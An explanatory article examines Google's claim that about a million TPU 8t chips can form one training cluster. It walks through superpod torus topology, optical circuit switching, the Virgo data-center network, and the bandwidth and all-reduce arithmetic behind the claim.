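# Google's claim of million-TPU clusters with eighth-generation TPUs

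## What did Google say about million-chip clusters?

Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, are chips that Google designs for training and running AI models. On 22 April 2026, at its Cloud Next conference, Google announced the eighth generation, the first to come as two chips. TPU 8t is for training, and TPU 8i is for inference, which means running trained models. Google claimed that about a million TPU 8t chips can work as a single training cluster. Direct links join the chips in groups of up to 9,600, which Google calls superpods, and other networks connect the superpods.

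### The wordings

Google's staff made the claim in several posts that day, with important differences in wording. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, gave the strongest version in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. He wrote that TPU 8t can achieve near-linear scaling with "up to a million chips in a single logical cluster". Near-linear scaling means that throughput, the amount of training work done per second, grows almost in proportion to the number of chips.

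*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a more technical account, refers to "more than 1 million TPU chips in a single training cluster". *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) gives figures of 134,000 TPUs in a single data center and more than one million "across multiple data center sites".

Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, uses both "up to a million" and "more than one million", one in a heading and the other in the text beneath it. These don't quite agree, since the first is a maximum and the second is a minimum. Google probably didn't mean anything by the difference, and "about a million" is a fair reading.

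The chips' location matters more. Nothing in Google's posts supports the idea of a million chips in one building, and the figure for one data center is less than a seventh as large. Someone who read only the launch post could easily get the wrong impression, but ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), a trade press report from the event, made the distinction clear.

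Google's statements also differ on where near-linear scaling applies. Vahdat claimed it for the full million chips. Gupta and Mugazambi claimed it for the 134,000 chips of one data center, in the sentences after their million-chip figure. Vahdat and Lohmeyer used the phrase for superpods and for the data center network, without giving a number of chips. So the strongest claim, a million chips with almost no loss of efficiency, rests on one sentence in the launch post.

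### Why one model needs so many chips

Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A TPU is a chip that does this and not much else. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* dates the line to 2015 and contrasts it with the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia sells for the same purpose. A GPU distributes work to thousands of small cores as it runs, while a TPU has a few very large matrix units, in which numbers flow through a grid of arithmetic circuits without going back to memory after each operation. A compiler, the program that translates a researcher's code into instructions for the chip, decides beforehand where every number is stored and when chips exchange data. According to StorageReview, that predictability helps when tens of thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. The drawback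 is that irregular work, which doesn't break down into large dense matrices, runs less efficiently.

One TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up four terabytes at full precision, which uses four bytes per weight. Storing one copy would therefore take 19 chips, and training needs much more memory than that.

Time is the other limit. The chip's peak speed is 12.6 petaFLOP/s, or 12.6 million billion arithmetic operations per second, in FP4, a 4-bit number format. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, a round figure for a very large model, would take about 250 years on one chip and under ten days on a superpod of 9,600 chips. No real run sustains peak speed throughout, but the difference shows why developers divide the job among many chips.

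The simplest way to divide it is data parallelism. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and training then goes in steps:

1. Each group processes a different batch of examples and works out how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors. This set of proposed changes is the gradient.
2. The groups combine their gradients. With N groups, the combined gradient is $g = (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N)/N$.
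3. Every group applies the same update to its own copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

The adding-up in the middle is called an all-reduce, which sums numbers held on many chips and gives every chip the total. If four chips hold 3, 5, 1 and 7, all four hold 16 afterwards. For a trillion-weight model, the chips have to do this for a trillion separate numbers at each of a training run's many steps.

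A model too big for one chip also has to be split within each group. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. StorageReview says large jobs typically combine both with data parallelism. Each kind of split creates its own traffic between chips.

In synchronized training, no copy can start the next step until the total arrives, so the slowest chip or link delays all the others. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, warn that one "straggler" can slow down a whole cluster, and that the traffic comes in intense bursts lasting milliseconds, when huge numbers of chips send data at once. A million-chip cluster is therefore useful for training one model only if its networks can carry the exchanges quickly enough that the chips don't spend their time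 waiting.

### Three levels of network

Engineers distinguish three ways of connecting more chips. Scale-up means joining chips within one pod, through the fastest links available. Scale-out means joining pods within a data center. Scale-across means joining data centers. Google uses a different network for each, and the sizes it gave for TPU 8t are these:

| Level | What it connects | Network | Chips | Equivalent in superpods |
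|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Chips in one superpod | Inter-chip interconnect (ICI) | 9,600 | 1 |
| Scale-out | Superpods in one data center | Virgo Network | About 134,000 | About 14 |
| Scale-across | Several data center sites | Jupiter | More than 1 million | About 104 or more |

The last column divides a million chips by the number in each unit. At 9,600 chips per superpod, a million-chip cluster is roughly 104 superpods. At 134,000 chips per Virgo fabric (a set of switches and links that works as one network), it is about 7.5 fabrics. A million chips therefore need at least eight fabrics, since seven full ones hold only about 938,000. If some sites hold less than a full fabric, the cluster may need more.

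ICI links TPUs directly to one another, forming a three-dimensional grid in each superpod. Virgo, which was new in April 2026, connects the superpods through two layers of switches. Jupiter, which is older, is Google's general data center network and normally connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers. Siman-Tov and Singh briefly mention that Google also uses Jupiter between sites for very large training runs.

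In the launch post, Vahdat credited the million chips to Virgo and two pieces of software, JAX and Pathways, but left out Jupiter. Virgo's stated limit is about 134,000 chips in a single fabric. Reaching a million also requires Jupiter, which Google already had, and software that can divide one job between sites.

The levels also differ greatly in speed. ITPro reports that each TPU 8t has 19.2 terabits per second of bandwidth for scale-up and 400 gigabits per second for scale-out. By those figures, a chip can exchange data 48 times as fast within its superpod as with chips in other superpods. Google's April posts don't give a per-chip rate for traffic between sites.

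The usual measure of a whole network's capacity is bisection bandwidth. This is the total data rate of the links between two equal halves of the chips, with the halves chosen to make that total as small as possible. If it is low, fast links elsewhere help little, because an all-reduce combines numbers from both halves and must send data between them. StorageReview says that in training generally, any shortage of capacity between parts of the network directly lengthens each step.

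Google says one Virgo fabric has a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second and calls the fabric non-blocking, meaning its switches can carry every chip's traffic at full rate at once. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* judged the million-chip scale to be an advantage over Nvidia, but it printed the bandwidth with the symbol for petabytes, which would make it eight times too high. Google published no bisection bandwidth for the million-chip level, which is the number an outsider would most want. The narrowest cut at that level would presumably run between sites.

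Siman-Tov and Singh say that training demands now exceed the power and space of a single data center. On their account, the reason to spread a job over several sites, despite the worse links between them, is to get enough electricity and floor space rather than to gain speed.

### What "cluster" means

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from the word "cluster", which people use for all three levels. Google's product page defines a TPU pod as a "physical cluster" of chips on a specialized network. Tom's Hardware calls the 9,600 chips of a superpod a single cluster, but its headline refers to a million TPUs per cluster. Gupta and Mugazambi switch meanings between neighboring sentences. They want to scale training "beyond a single cluster", and then announce a million chips in a single training cluster. The passage makes sense if the first "cluster" means the equipment in one data center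 and the second means all the equipment working on one job, wherever it is.

A superpod is a physical cluster, with racks of chips connected by cables. A Virgo fabric is also physical, but it is much larger, and traffic between its superpods passes through switches. At a million chips, "cluster" refers to an arrangement in software.

In the launch post, "logical" describes how the cluster appears to a program, as opposed to how it is physically laid out. One program can use a million chips as a single set, even though the chips are in different buildings and the connections between them run at very different speeds. Researchers write the training program using JAX, a programming library, and Pathways spreads the program over many pods. ITPro says Pathways makes the pods act as one unified cluster.

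The term "single logical cluster" leaves open how far apart the sites are and how often they would exchange updates. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote of turning "globally distributed infrastructure" into one seamless supercomputer, while Siman-Tov and Singh used the slogan "campus-as-a-computer", which suggests a much smaller area. None of the April posts gives a distance or an update frequency. The term could describe eight sites that train mostly on their own and compare results now and then, or a far more demanding system in which a million chips complete an all-reduce together at every step.

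### What kind of claim it is

Google described what its product can do, but did not report a training run. It said that TPU 8t "can provide" near-linear scaling, that Virgo "can link" 134,000 chips, and that "we can now scale" to more than a million. None of Google's four April posts on the subject names a model that anyone trained on a million TPUs, or gives a measured speed for a job of that size.

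Even the performance figures for the smaller levels are specifications rather than measurements. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that a full Virgo fabric delivers over 1,700 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s) with near-linear scaling. Apart from rounding, that is the combined peak speed of its chips, since 134,000 chips at 12.6 petaFLOP/s each come to about 1,690 exaFLOP/s. A real job would achieve less because chips spend some time waiting, and "near-linear" is supposed to indicate how much less.

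Google's engineers are in a good position to know what their design should support, though their expectation is weaker evidence than a demonstrated result. The company designs the chips, networks and software together, and Vahdat wrote that it derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of training trillion-parameter models.

The chips were not yet on sale in April, when Vahdat described both as "coming soon", with general availability later in the year. StorageReview repeated the million-chip figure and added, without giving a source, that deployments had not yet reached it. On 9 November 2026 Google announced two more systems in the same generation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google's product page still marked TPU 8t "Coming soon" after the new systems were added, and listed the previous generation, Ironwood, as generally available. Those labels describe availability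 to cloud customers. Google trains its own Gemini models on TPUs and could already be using TPU 8t internally, so the labels don't show how many of the chips are in use.

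## How are 9,600 chips joined into one superpod?

The way the links run inside a superpod determines which kinds of training traffic are cheap and which are slow.

### Chips, trays and racks

TPU 8t chips sit four to a tray, and the trays fill racks. Google gave more detail at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a superpod has 300 racks, which works out at 32 chips, or eight trays, per rack. Google's totals for the superpod are the chip's peak FP4 speed and its memory, each multiplied by 9,600:

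- Speed: 9,600 × 12.6 petaFLOP/s = 120,960 petaFLOP/s, or about 121 exaFLOP/s.
- Memory: 9,600 × 216 gigabytes = 2,073,600 gigabytes, or about 2 petabytes.

The chips also need ordinary processors to feed them data. TPU 8t uses Google's Arm-based Axion processors. TPU 8tx, one of the two systems Google added in November 2026, uses AMD processors instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*.

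The superpod's basic design comes from TPU v4, which Google has used since 2020 and which *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Pods grew quickly up to TPU v4 and have grown slowly in the last two generations. The figures for the chips between TPU v4 and TPU 8t come from Google Cloud's customer documentation page *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*.

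| Training chip | Chips in the largest pod | Growth over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 | |
| TPU v3 | 1,024 | 4 times |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 4 times |
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 2.2 times |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 3% |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 4% |

Google's claim of nearly three times the computing power per pod therefore depends almost entirely on faster chips, and much of their speedup comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Ironwood peaks at 4.6 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and xpu.pub's independent analysis, *Google TPUv8*, notes that Ironwood had no faster 4-bit mode. Gupta and Mugazambi say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of TPU 8t's matrix unit. That implies about 6.3 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, only 37% more than Ironwood. A training run that needs 8-bit precision for most of its work would speed up by far less than a factor of three.

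### Fast links and "shared" memory

StorageReview reports that TPU 8t has 19.2 terabits per second of ICI bandwidth, double Ironwood's. In the launch post, Vahdat gave that figure for TPU 8i and said only that TPU 8t had twice its predecessor's bandwidth. The two accounts are consistent, because Google Cloud lists Ironwood at 1,200 gigabytes per second, or 9.6 terabits, and twice that is 19.2.

The 19.2 terabits per second almost certainly counts both directions. Google Cloud labels its figures "bidirectional", which could mean either the sum of the two directions or the rate in each. It lists the older TPU v5p at 1,200 gigabytes per second. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide to large-scale training *How To Scale Your Model*, gives that chip's links a one-way rate of 100 gigabytes per second each. Its six links therefore total 600 one way, half of Google's figure, so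 Google must be adding the two directions together. A TPU 8t can thus send 9.6 terabits per second and receive 9.6 at the same time. If its six links are equal, each carries 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, per second each way.

This also affects the comparison with the scale-out network. Manufacturers normally rate data center network ports per direction, so ICI is probably 24 times as fast, not 48.

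The superpod's two petabytes of memory consist of 9,600 separate memories, one for each chip, though Vahdat described them as "a single, massive pool of memory" and Google Cloud's infrastructure post of the same day used the words "shared" and "unified". A chip reads its own memory at 6,528 gigabytes per second. It receives data from other chips' memories over ICI, at no more than 1,200 gigabytes per second with all six links receiving at once, or 200 over a single link. Data from a distant chip also has to pass through other chips on the way. "Shared" means that a chip can access any of this memory without using the slower data center network. The software still has to place each piece of the model sensibly, because a program that treated the memory as uniform would spend much of its time waiting for data.

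### Rings in three dimensions

ICI joins the chips in a 3D torus. Each chip has a position (x, y, z) in a grid and links to six neighbors, one on either side along each axis. The last chip in every row links back to the first, forming a ring, so no chip in a row of 16 is more than eight links from any other in the same row. How To Scale Your Model notes that the number of links per chip stays the same however large the grid grows. That keeps the wiring simple and cheap.

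TPU v2 and v3 used a flat torus with four neighbors per chip. One reason for adding a third dimension was to increase bisection bandwidth, the rate at which two halves of the network can exchange data. Jouppi and colleagues say this was a concern for a flat torus of 4,096 chips. Arranged as 64 × 64, the chips form 64 rows, each connected in a ring. A cut through the middle severs two links in each ring, or 128 in all. Arranged as 16 × 16 × 16, the chips form 256 rings in any one direction, and the same cut severs 512 links. The two halves can then exchange four times as much data over links of the same speed.

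Rings are also a natural fit for the all-reduce. Suppose the four chips that held 3, 5, 1 and 7 in the earlier example form a ring, A, B, C and D:

1. A sends 3 to B, which adds its own 5 and gets 8.
2. B sends 8 to C, which gets 9.
3. C sends 9 to D, which gets 16, the total.
4. D sends 16 to A, A passes it to B, and B passes it to C.

That takes six steps, and on its own it would leave most of the ring idle. In real training each chip holds a long list of numbers, so the software cuts the list into four parts and starts each part at a different chip. All four chips then send and receive at every step, only to and from neighbors.

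With N chips and a list of size S, each chip sends $2S(N-1)/N$. That is 1.5 times the list for four chips and 1.92 times for 24, and it always stays below twice the list, so a longer ring adds little to the data each chip sends. For a one-gigabyte list and a ring of 24 TPU 8t chips, sending at 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, the transfer would take at least 4.8 milliseconds. The number of steps grows from six with four chips to 46 with 24, and each step adds a small delay. To add up numbers across the whole grid, the chips can repeat this process along one axis after another.

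The wraparound matters here too. Without it, most communication takes about twice as long, according to How To Scale Your Model.

### Fitting a model to the grid

Each way of splitting a training job can use its own set of wires in the torus. According to StorageReview, the largest jobs typically use one axis each for data, tensor and pipeline parallelism.

In a group of 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16, the long axis could hold 16 pipeline stages, each with a different group of the model's layers. The first short axis could split each stage's matrices among eight chips, and the second could hold eight copies of the model, each occupying 128 chips. Chips would pass the results of one group of layers to the next along the long axis and swap pieces of matrix calculations along the first short axis. Gradients would travel only along the second short axis, so each gradient all-reduce would involve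 just eight chips in a ring, with 128 such rings working at the same time.

Other arrangements are possible. Jouppi and colleagues say that TPU v4 users put data parallelism on one axis and tensor parallelism on the other two, splitting matrices by width and by length. The grid's shape can also change. For 512 chips, a job that relies on pipelining might do best with a long 4 × 4 × 32 block, while an 8 × 8 × 8 cube has the highest bisection bandwidth. Google's engineers made jobs 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast by varying the shape and the training settings together. The paper's figures don't separate the two effects, so the shape alone may account for only part of the speedup.

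### Hops, experts and Boardfly

Data for a chip that isn't a neighbor has to hop from chip to chip. In an A × B × C torus with even sides, the longest trip is $A/2 + B/2 + C/2$ hops, halfway around each ring. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops for the 8 × 8 × 16 arrangement.

Google hasn't said how it arranges the chips in a full TPU 8t superpod. A 20 × 20 × 24 grid would hold all 9,600, and its longest trip would be 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 hops, with an average of 16. TPU v5p's pod isn't a cube either. It is 16 × 20 × 28, according to How To Scale Your Model, and its longest trip is also 32 hops. A worked example in the same guide assumes about a microsecond per hop on an older chip. At that rate, the longest trip would take about 32 microseconds.

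A ring all-reduce avoids long trips, but mixture-of-experts models can't always avoid them. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so in every layer that uses experts, tokens have to travel to them and the results have to come back. Any chip may need to reach any other, a pattern called all-to-all.

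Longer trips use more network capacity as well as taking more time, because a message that crosses 16 links takes up bandwidth on all 16. If every chip in the 20 × 20 × 24 grid sent equal amounts of data to all the others, each could send at most 9.6 ÷ 16 = 0.6 terabits per second of its own data, not much more than its 0.4 terabits on the scale-out network. The total ICI bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to how well a full superpod handles this kind of traffic. Real jobs can reduce the problem by keeping related experts close together. In a cube of 512 chips, the average trip is six hops, and the same calculation gives 1.6 terabits per second.

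Changing the grid's wiring can also raise all-to-all throughput. Jouppi and colleagues tested a "twisted" torus, in which the wraparound links join rows at an offset to shorten the longest paths. Measured throughput rose by 63% on 128 chips and by 31% on 256.

Google still kept the torus for TPU 8t. Most training traffic still suits rings, and StorageReview argues that the large batches used in training take so long to compute that communication delays are a small part of each step. Inference is more sensitive to these delays because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the chips to finish exchanging data.

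For TPU 8i, Google therefore replaced the torus with Boardfly, a layout based on a 2008 network design called Dragonfly. Four chips form a board with 16 outward links. Eight boards form a group, and each board uses 11 of its links to connect directly to the other boards in its group. The remaining five links on each board give the group 40 outward connections, enough to reach each of the other 35 groups directly. The 36 groups contain 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Data crosses the network in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024 chips, and Google says this cuts delays by up to half for workloads with heavy communication. The tradeoffs are a pod about an eighth the size of a TPU 8t superpod and, according to StorageReview, somewhat less bandwidth for ring traffic.

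Hop counts are a poor guide to latency when the hardware differs. According to *Torus topology*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the TPU torus often delivers small messages between a model's experts sooner than Nvidia's switches do, even though messages through the switches need only one hop.

### Changing the shape with light

The links that close the rings run through optical circuit switches. Jouppi and Swing (2023) explained at an earlier Hot Chips that such a switch uses mirrors to make a direct light path between two fibers. Google sets the mirrors when it assigns chips to a job. The switch passes the light along without reading each packet of data to decide where to send it, as an ordinary network switch does.

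In TPU v4 the switches connect blocks of 64 chips, arranged 4 × 4 × 4. Jouppi and colleagues chose that size because a cube has the best bisection bandwidth and 64 chips with their host processors fit in one rack. Electrical cables join the chips inside the block. Each of the block's six faces has 16 optical links, for a total of 96. Matching links on opposite faces go to the same switch, so each block connects to 48 switches. Each switch has enough working ports for 64 blocks, so a full pod has 4,096 chips.

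The switches can change how two blocks, A and B, are connected without anyone moving a cable. If they connect A's top face to its bottom face, A's vertical rows close into rings of four chips. If they instead connect A's top to B's bottom and B's top to A's bottom, the rows become rings of eight, and the two blocks form a 4 × 4 × 8 torus of 128 chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) add in *TPUv7* that the two blocks can be in completely different parts of the data center.

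Google calls the set of chips joined for one job a slice. With TPU v3, a 256-chip slice needed 256 idle chips next to one another. With TPU v4, the scheduler can build a slice that size from any four free blocks, and it can also build less regular shapes such as 4 × 4 × 12. The same flexibility lets Google replace a block that contains a broken chip. The optical equipment that makes this possible accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power use.

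Ironwood kept the 64-chip block. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) lists 96 optical fibers, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board connections for each rack, and a superpod has 144 such racks. The block size for TPU 8t is less certain. StorageReview says that the switches join "cubes" into superpods, but neither it nor Google's April posts give the size of a cube. A 64-chip block would fit the total, since 150 of them make 9,600 chips and can be stacked into a 20 × 20 × 24 arrangement. But at 32 chips per rack, each block would have to span two racks. Google may have done that, or it may have changed the block.

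Customers may not be able to use a whole superpod as one slice. Google Cloud supports single-slice training on up to 6,144 of the 8,960 chips in a TPU v5p pod. For Ironwood, Patel and colleagues put the limit at 2,048 of 9,216 chips in November 2025, noting that larger slices bring diminishing benefits because faults interrupt them more often. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8t's switches can create slices of any size or shape, but Google may not offer all of them. A job that outgrows its slice must send some of its traffic over the data center network, even when all its chips are in the same superpod.

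## How does the Virgo Network join 134,000 chips in one data center?

When a training job is too large for one slice, some of its data must travel between chips that ICI doesn't connect. In earlier generations, that traffic went over Jupiter, along with everything else in Google's data centers. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8t is the first TPU with its own network, Virgo, for this traffic.

### Why Google built a second network

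According to Google Cloud, Google put Jupiter into production in 2012, when its data centers mainly served search, video and other internet services. In the podcast *Masterclass on Google's TPU v8 Networking*, semiconductor analysts Sekar and Lyons (2026) say that people use such services at different times, so the peaks in traffic mostly even out, whereas the chips in an AI training job all send data at once.

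Designers of general networks take advantage of the way traffic evens out. StorageReview says they usually "oversubscribe" the upper layers, giving them less capacity than the machines below could use. Suppose 24 machines share a switch with only eight links of the same speed to the rest of the network. That works well as long as no more than eight machines need to send data outside at once. If all 24 do, the transfer takes three times as long, and in synchronized training every other chip in the job waits for it.

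Ordinary monitoring can miss the problem. Siman-Tov and Singh show training traffic that fills links for less than a millisecond at a time. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) gives the conventional monitoring interval as 30 seconds. Averaged over that interval, a link that is full for 10 milliseconds of every second and otherwise idle would look 1% busy.

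Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, say that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of TPU v5p chips, long before Virgo. But each chip's share of the old network's bandwidth was small. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 50 gigabits per second for TPU v5p and 100 for Ironwood. Siman-Tov and Singh add that separate networks let Google upgrade one without disrupting the others and design Virgo alongside each new chip.

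TPU 8t racks connect to both the Jupiter and Virgo networks. Training data comes in from storage over Jupiter, and saved copies of the model go back the same way. Gradients bound for other superpods go over Virgo. Network engineers call the storage traffic north-south and the traffic between superpods east-west. Google also offers Virgo with Nvidia's GPUs.

### More ports, fewer layers

Virgo has two layers of "high-radix" switches, which have many ports. Chips attach to the first layer, and the second layer connects the first-layer switches to one another. To make such a network non-blocking, designers give each first-layer switch as much capacity to the second layer as to its chips, so only half of its ports can serve chips.

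Suppose the network has to connect 32 chips. With eight-port switches, two layers are enough:

- Eight first-layer switches serve four chips each and have four links upward.
- Four second-layer switches have one link to each of the eight first-layer switches.

A message passes through at most three switches, one on the way up, one at the top and one on the way down. With four-port switches, each first-layer switch could serve only two chips, and two layers could connect only eight. Connecting all 32 chips would take four layers, and a message between distant chips would pass through seven switches.

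In general, switches with $k$ ports can connect $k^2/2$ chips in two layers and $k^3/4$ in three.

| Ports per switch | Chips in two layers | Chips in three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 512 | 131,072 | About 33.6 million |

Fewer layers also mean less delay. Siman-Tov and Singh say Virgo's "unloaded" latency, the delay when no other traffic is competing for the links, is 40% lower than the previous generation's. The longest route passes through five switches in a three-layer network and three in a two-layer network, which is also a 40% reduction. The match may be a coincidence, since Google doesn't explain the figure or give the delay in microseconds. An unloaded figure also doesn't show how Virgo performs during the bursts it was built for.

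### Parallel planes

A two-layer network for 134,000 chips needs switches with about 520 ports, according to the formula. If each port ran at 400 gigabits per second, one switch would have to carry 208 terabits per second. Virgo's "multi-planar" design avoids the need for switches with that much capacity by running several planes side by side. Each plane is a complete network that reaches every chip but supplies only part of each chip's bandwidth.

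A switch that carries 51.2 terabits per second in total could be divided into 128 ports of 400 gigabits or 512 ports of 100 gigabits. Two layers of these switches could connect only 8,192 chips with the larger ports, fewer than one superpod, but 131,072 with the smaller ones. With the smaller ports, each chip would have four links, one to each of four identical planes, and still get 400 gigabits per second in total. Google would have to buy more switches, but it wouldn't need a third layer. Koley and Singh say that each plane also has its own control system, which limits the damage when something fails.

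Google hasn't said how many planes Virgo has. The most detailed outside account is a four-post thread on X by SemiAnalysis, reproduced in PulseAugur's *Google unveils TPUv8t and Virgo network architecture*. SemiAnalysis says one fabric joins 14 superpods, or 134,400 chips. Fourteen is the only number of full superpods that fits Google's "134,000", since 13 would make 124,800 chips and 15 would make 144,000.

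According to SemiAnalysis, the first-layer switches use 800-gigabit optical modules, each split into eight 100-gigabit links, and the second-layer switches use 400-gigabit modules, each split into four. This fits the four-plane example but doesn't prove that Virgo has four planes. Within a plane, the switches form a "full mesh", which in a two-layer network presumably means that every first-layer switch connects to every second-layer switch.

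According to the thread, Google doubles some of the links between the layers to keep the network non-blocking. This is probably because the links don't divide evenly among the switches. For example, if a first-layer switch has eight upward links and there are six second-layer switches, two of those six must get a second link. Otherwise a quarter of the upward capacity would go unused. Google's posts confirm the two layers and the planes, but not these details.

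Virgo's switches are probably not all optical circuit switches like those inside the superpod, though Sekar and Lyons say they are. An optical circuit switch connects each port to one other port until its mirrors move, which takes milliseconds, according to Jouppi and colleagues. That is too slow for traffic that comes in bursts of under a millisecond and goes to many destinations. Siman-Tov and Singh also discuss managing Virgo's buffers, the memory in which a switch holds packets until a link is free, and an optical circuit switch has no buffers. StorageReview makes the weaker claim that Google uses optical switches somewhere in Virgo, partly to route around failures. That could be true, though Google doesn't mention it in its posts on Virgo.

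### Bypassing the host processor

A fast fabric is of little use if data gets held up on its way into the chip. TPUs reach the data center network through network interface cards in their host servers. In earlier generations, StorageReview says, data from another pod arrived in two stages:

1. The network card wrote the data into the host server's own memory.
2. A second transfer copied it from there into the TPU's memory.

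Engineers call the stopover a bounce buffer. It adds delay and uses memory bandwidth and processor time that the host needs for preparing training data. Virgo's speed would have made this much worse. If four chips share a host, as on Ironwood, and each receives 400 gigabits per second, the host would have to write 200 gigabytes to memory every second and read it out again, and do the same for outgoing data.

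In TPU 8t, a feature called TPUDirect RDMA lets the network card move data straight to and from the TPU's memory, so the data no longer passes through the host. RDMA stands for remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without the other's processor handling the data. The host still runs the program and prepares the training data.

Jouppi and colleagues explain that chips in the same pod have been able to write directly into one another's memory since TPU v2 because ICI doesn't go through the host. TPUDirect RDMA similarly lets traffic between pods bypass the host. Nvidia has had an equivalent for years and, according to StorageReview, quotes a roughly tenfold improvement over going through the host. Gupta and Mugazambi claim lower latency and higher effective bandwidth for Google's version but don't give a figure.

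### Checking the totals

A full fabric has a combined peak speed of about 1,690 exaFLOP/s, or 1.69 million petaFLOP/s. This has also been reported as "1.6 million ExaFlops", which is about a thousand times too high, probably because someone confused exaFLOP/s with petaFLOP/s.

The other common error is confusing petabytes with petabits, which Tom's Hardware does in both its analysis and *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. A total of 47 petabytes per second would give each chip 2.8 terabits per second, seven times the reported speed of its connection to Virgo.

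ITPro's reported speed of 400 gigabits per second follows from two of Google's statements, though it doesn't appear in Google's April posts. Google Cloud lists 100 gigabits per second for Ironwood, the previous generation, and Siman-Tov and Singh say that Virgo gives TPU 8t "up to 4x" that generation's bandwidth. Because they say "up to", the actual speed could be lower.

Dividing the bisection bandwidth of 47 petabits per second by 134,400 chips gives about 350 gigabits per second each, an eighth less than 400. How to interpret this depends on how Google counted. In a non-blocking fabric, half of the chips can send to the other half at full speed. At 400 gigabits per second, those 67,200 chips would send about 26.9 petabits per second in one direction, or 53.8 counting both directions, and Google's figure matches neither.

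Google almost certainly counted both directions. If it had counted only one, each chip would send about 700 gigabits per second, seven times Ironwood's rate, which contradicts "up to 4x". Elsewhere, Google has counted only one direction. Jouppi and colleagues write that they count bandwidth per direction, and their bisection figure for a TPU v4 pod, 25,600 gigabytes per second, equals exactly 512 links at 50 gigabytes per second each, counted one way.

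Counting both directions still leaves an eighth of the bandwidth unexplained. Google may have rounded 3.5 up to 4 or subtracted some overhead. The upper layer may also have slightly less capacity than the chips could use, in which case the fabric isn't strictly non-blocking at 400 gigabits per second. Google hasn't published its counting method or the speed of each chip's network port, so 350 to 400 gigabits per second is the best available range.

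Sekar and Lyons compare Virgo's 47 petabits per second with Jupiter's 13.1 and call the difference about a fourfold improvement. For its "up to 4x" figure, Google instead compares the bandwidth of one TPU 8t with that of one previous-generation chip.

### Virgo against ICI

Counted in one direction, ICI is about 24 times as fast as Virgo for each chip. In the two previous training generations the gap was wider:

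| Chip | ICI | Data center network | ICI is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 4.8 Tb/s | 50 Gb/s | 96 times |
| Ironwood | 4.8 Tb/s | 100 Gb/s | 48 times |
| TPU 8t | 9.6 Tb/s | About 400 Gb/s | 24 times |

The gap has halved twice in two generations, so leaving the pod costs less than it used to, though it remains expensive.

These ratios apply to traffic that uses all six of a chip's links to its neighbors. ICI has no such advantage for traffic across a whole superpod. Jouppi and colleagues list 76,800 gigabytes per second between the two halves of an Ironwood superpod, or about 133 gigabits per second for each of the 4,608 chips in a half. Links twice as fast would give TPU 8t about 267, if Google arranges its slightly larger superpod in a similar shape. Virgo provides 350, so if every chip had to send data to the opposite half of its network, chips on Virgo could send faster than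 chips on ICI, despite the much greater distances. Virgo's switches maintain its full rate between any two halves, while ICI's torus was built for exchanges between neighbors.

### One synchronization, step by step

How much Virgo slows down training depends on how much data has to cross it. Suppose 14 superpods use data parallelism to train a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set of gradients is two terabytes. The chips can combine them in three stages:

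1. Inside each superpod, the chips add up their gradients over ICI and divide the result, so that each chip holds the superpod's total for a different part of the model. This is a reduce-scatter. Each part is 2 terabytes ÷ 9,600, or about 208 megabytes.
2. Each chip performs an all-reduce over Virgo with the 13 chips that hold the same part in the other superpods. By the ring formula, it sends $2 \times 208 \times 13/14 \approx 387$ megabytes.
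3. Inside each superpod, the chips pass the finished parts around over ICI until each has the totals it needs. This is an all-gather.

The second stage takes about 7.7 milliseconds at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second and 8.8 milliseconds at 350 gigabits per second. It would take 31 milliseconds at Ironwood's 100 gigabits per second.

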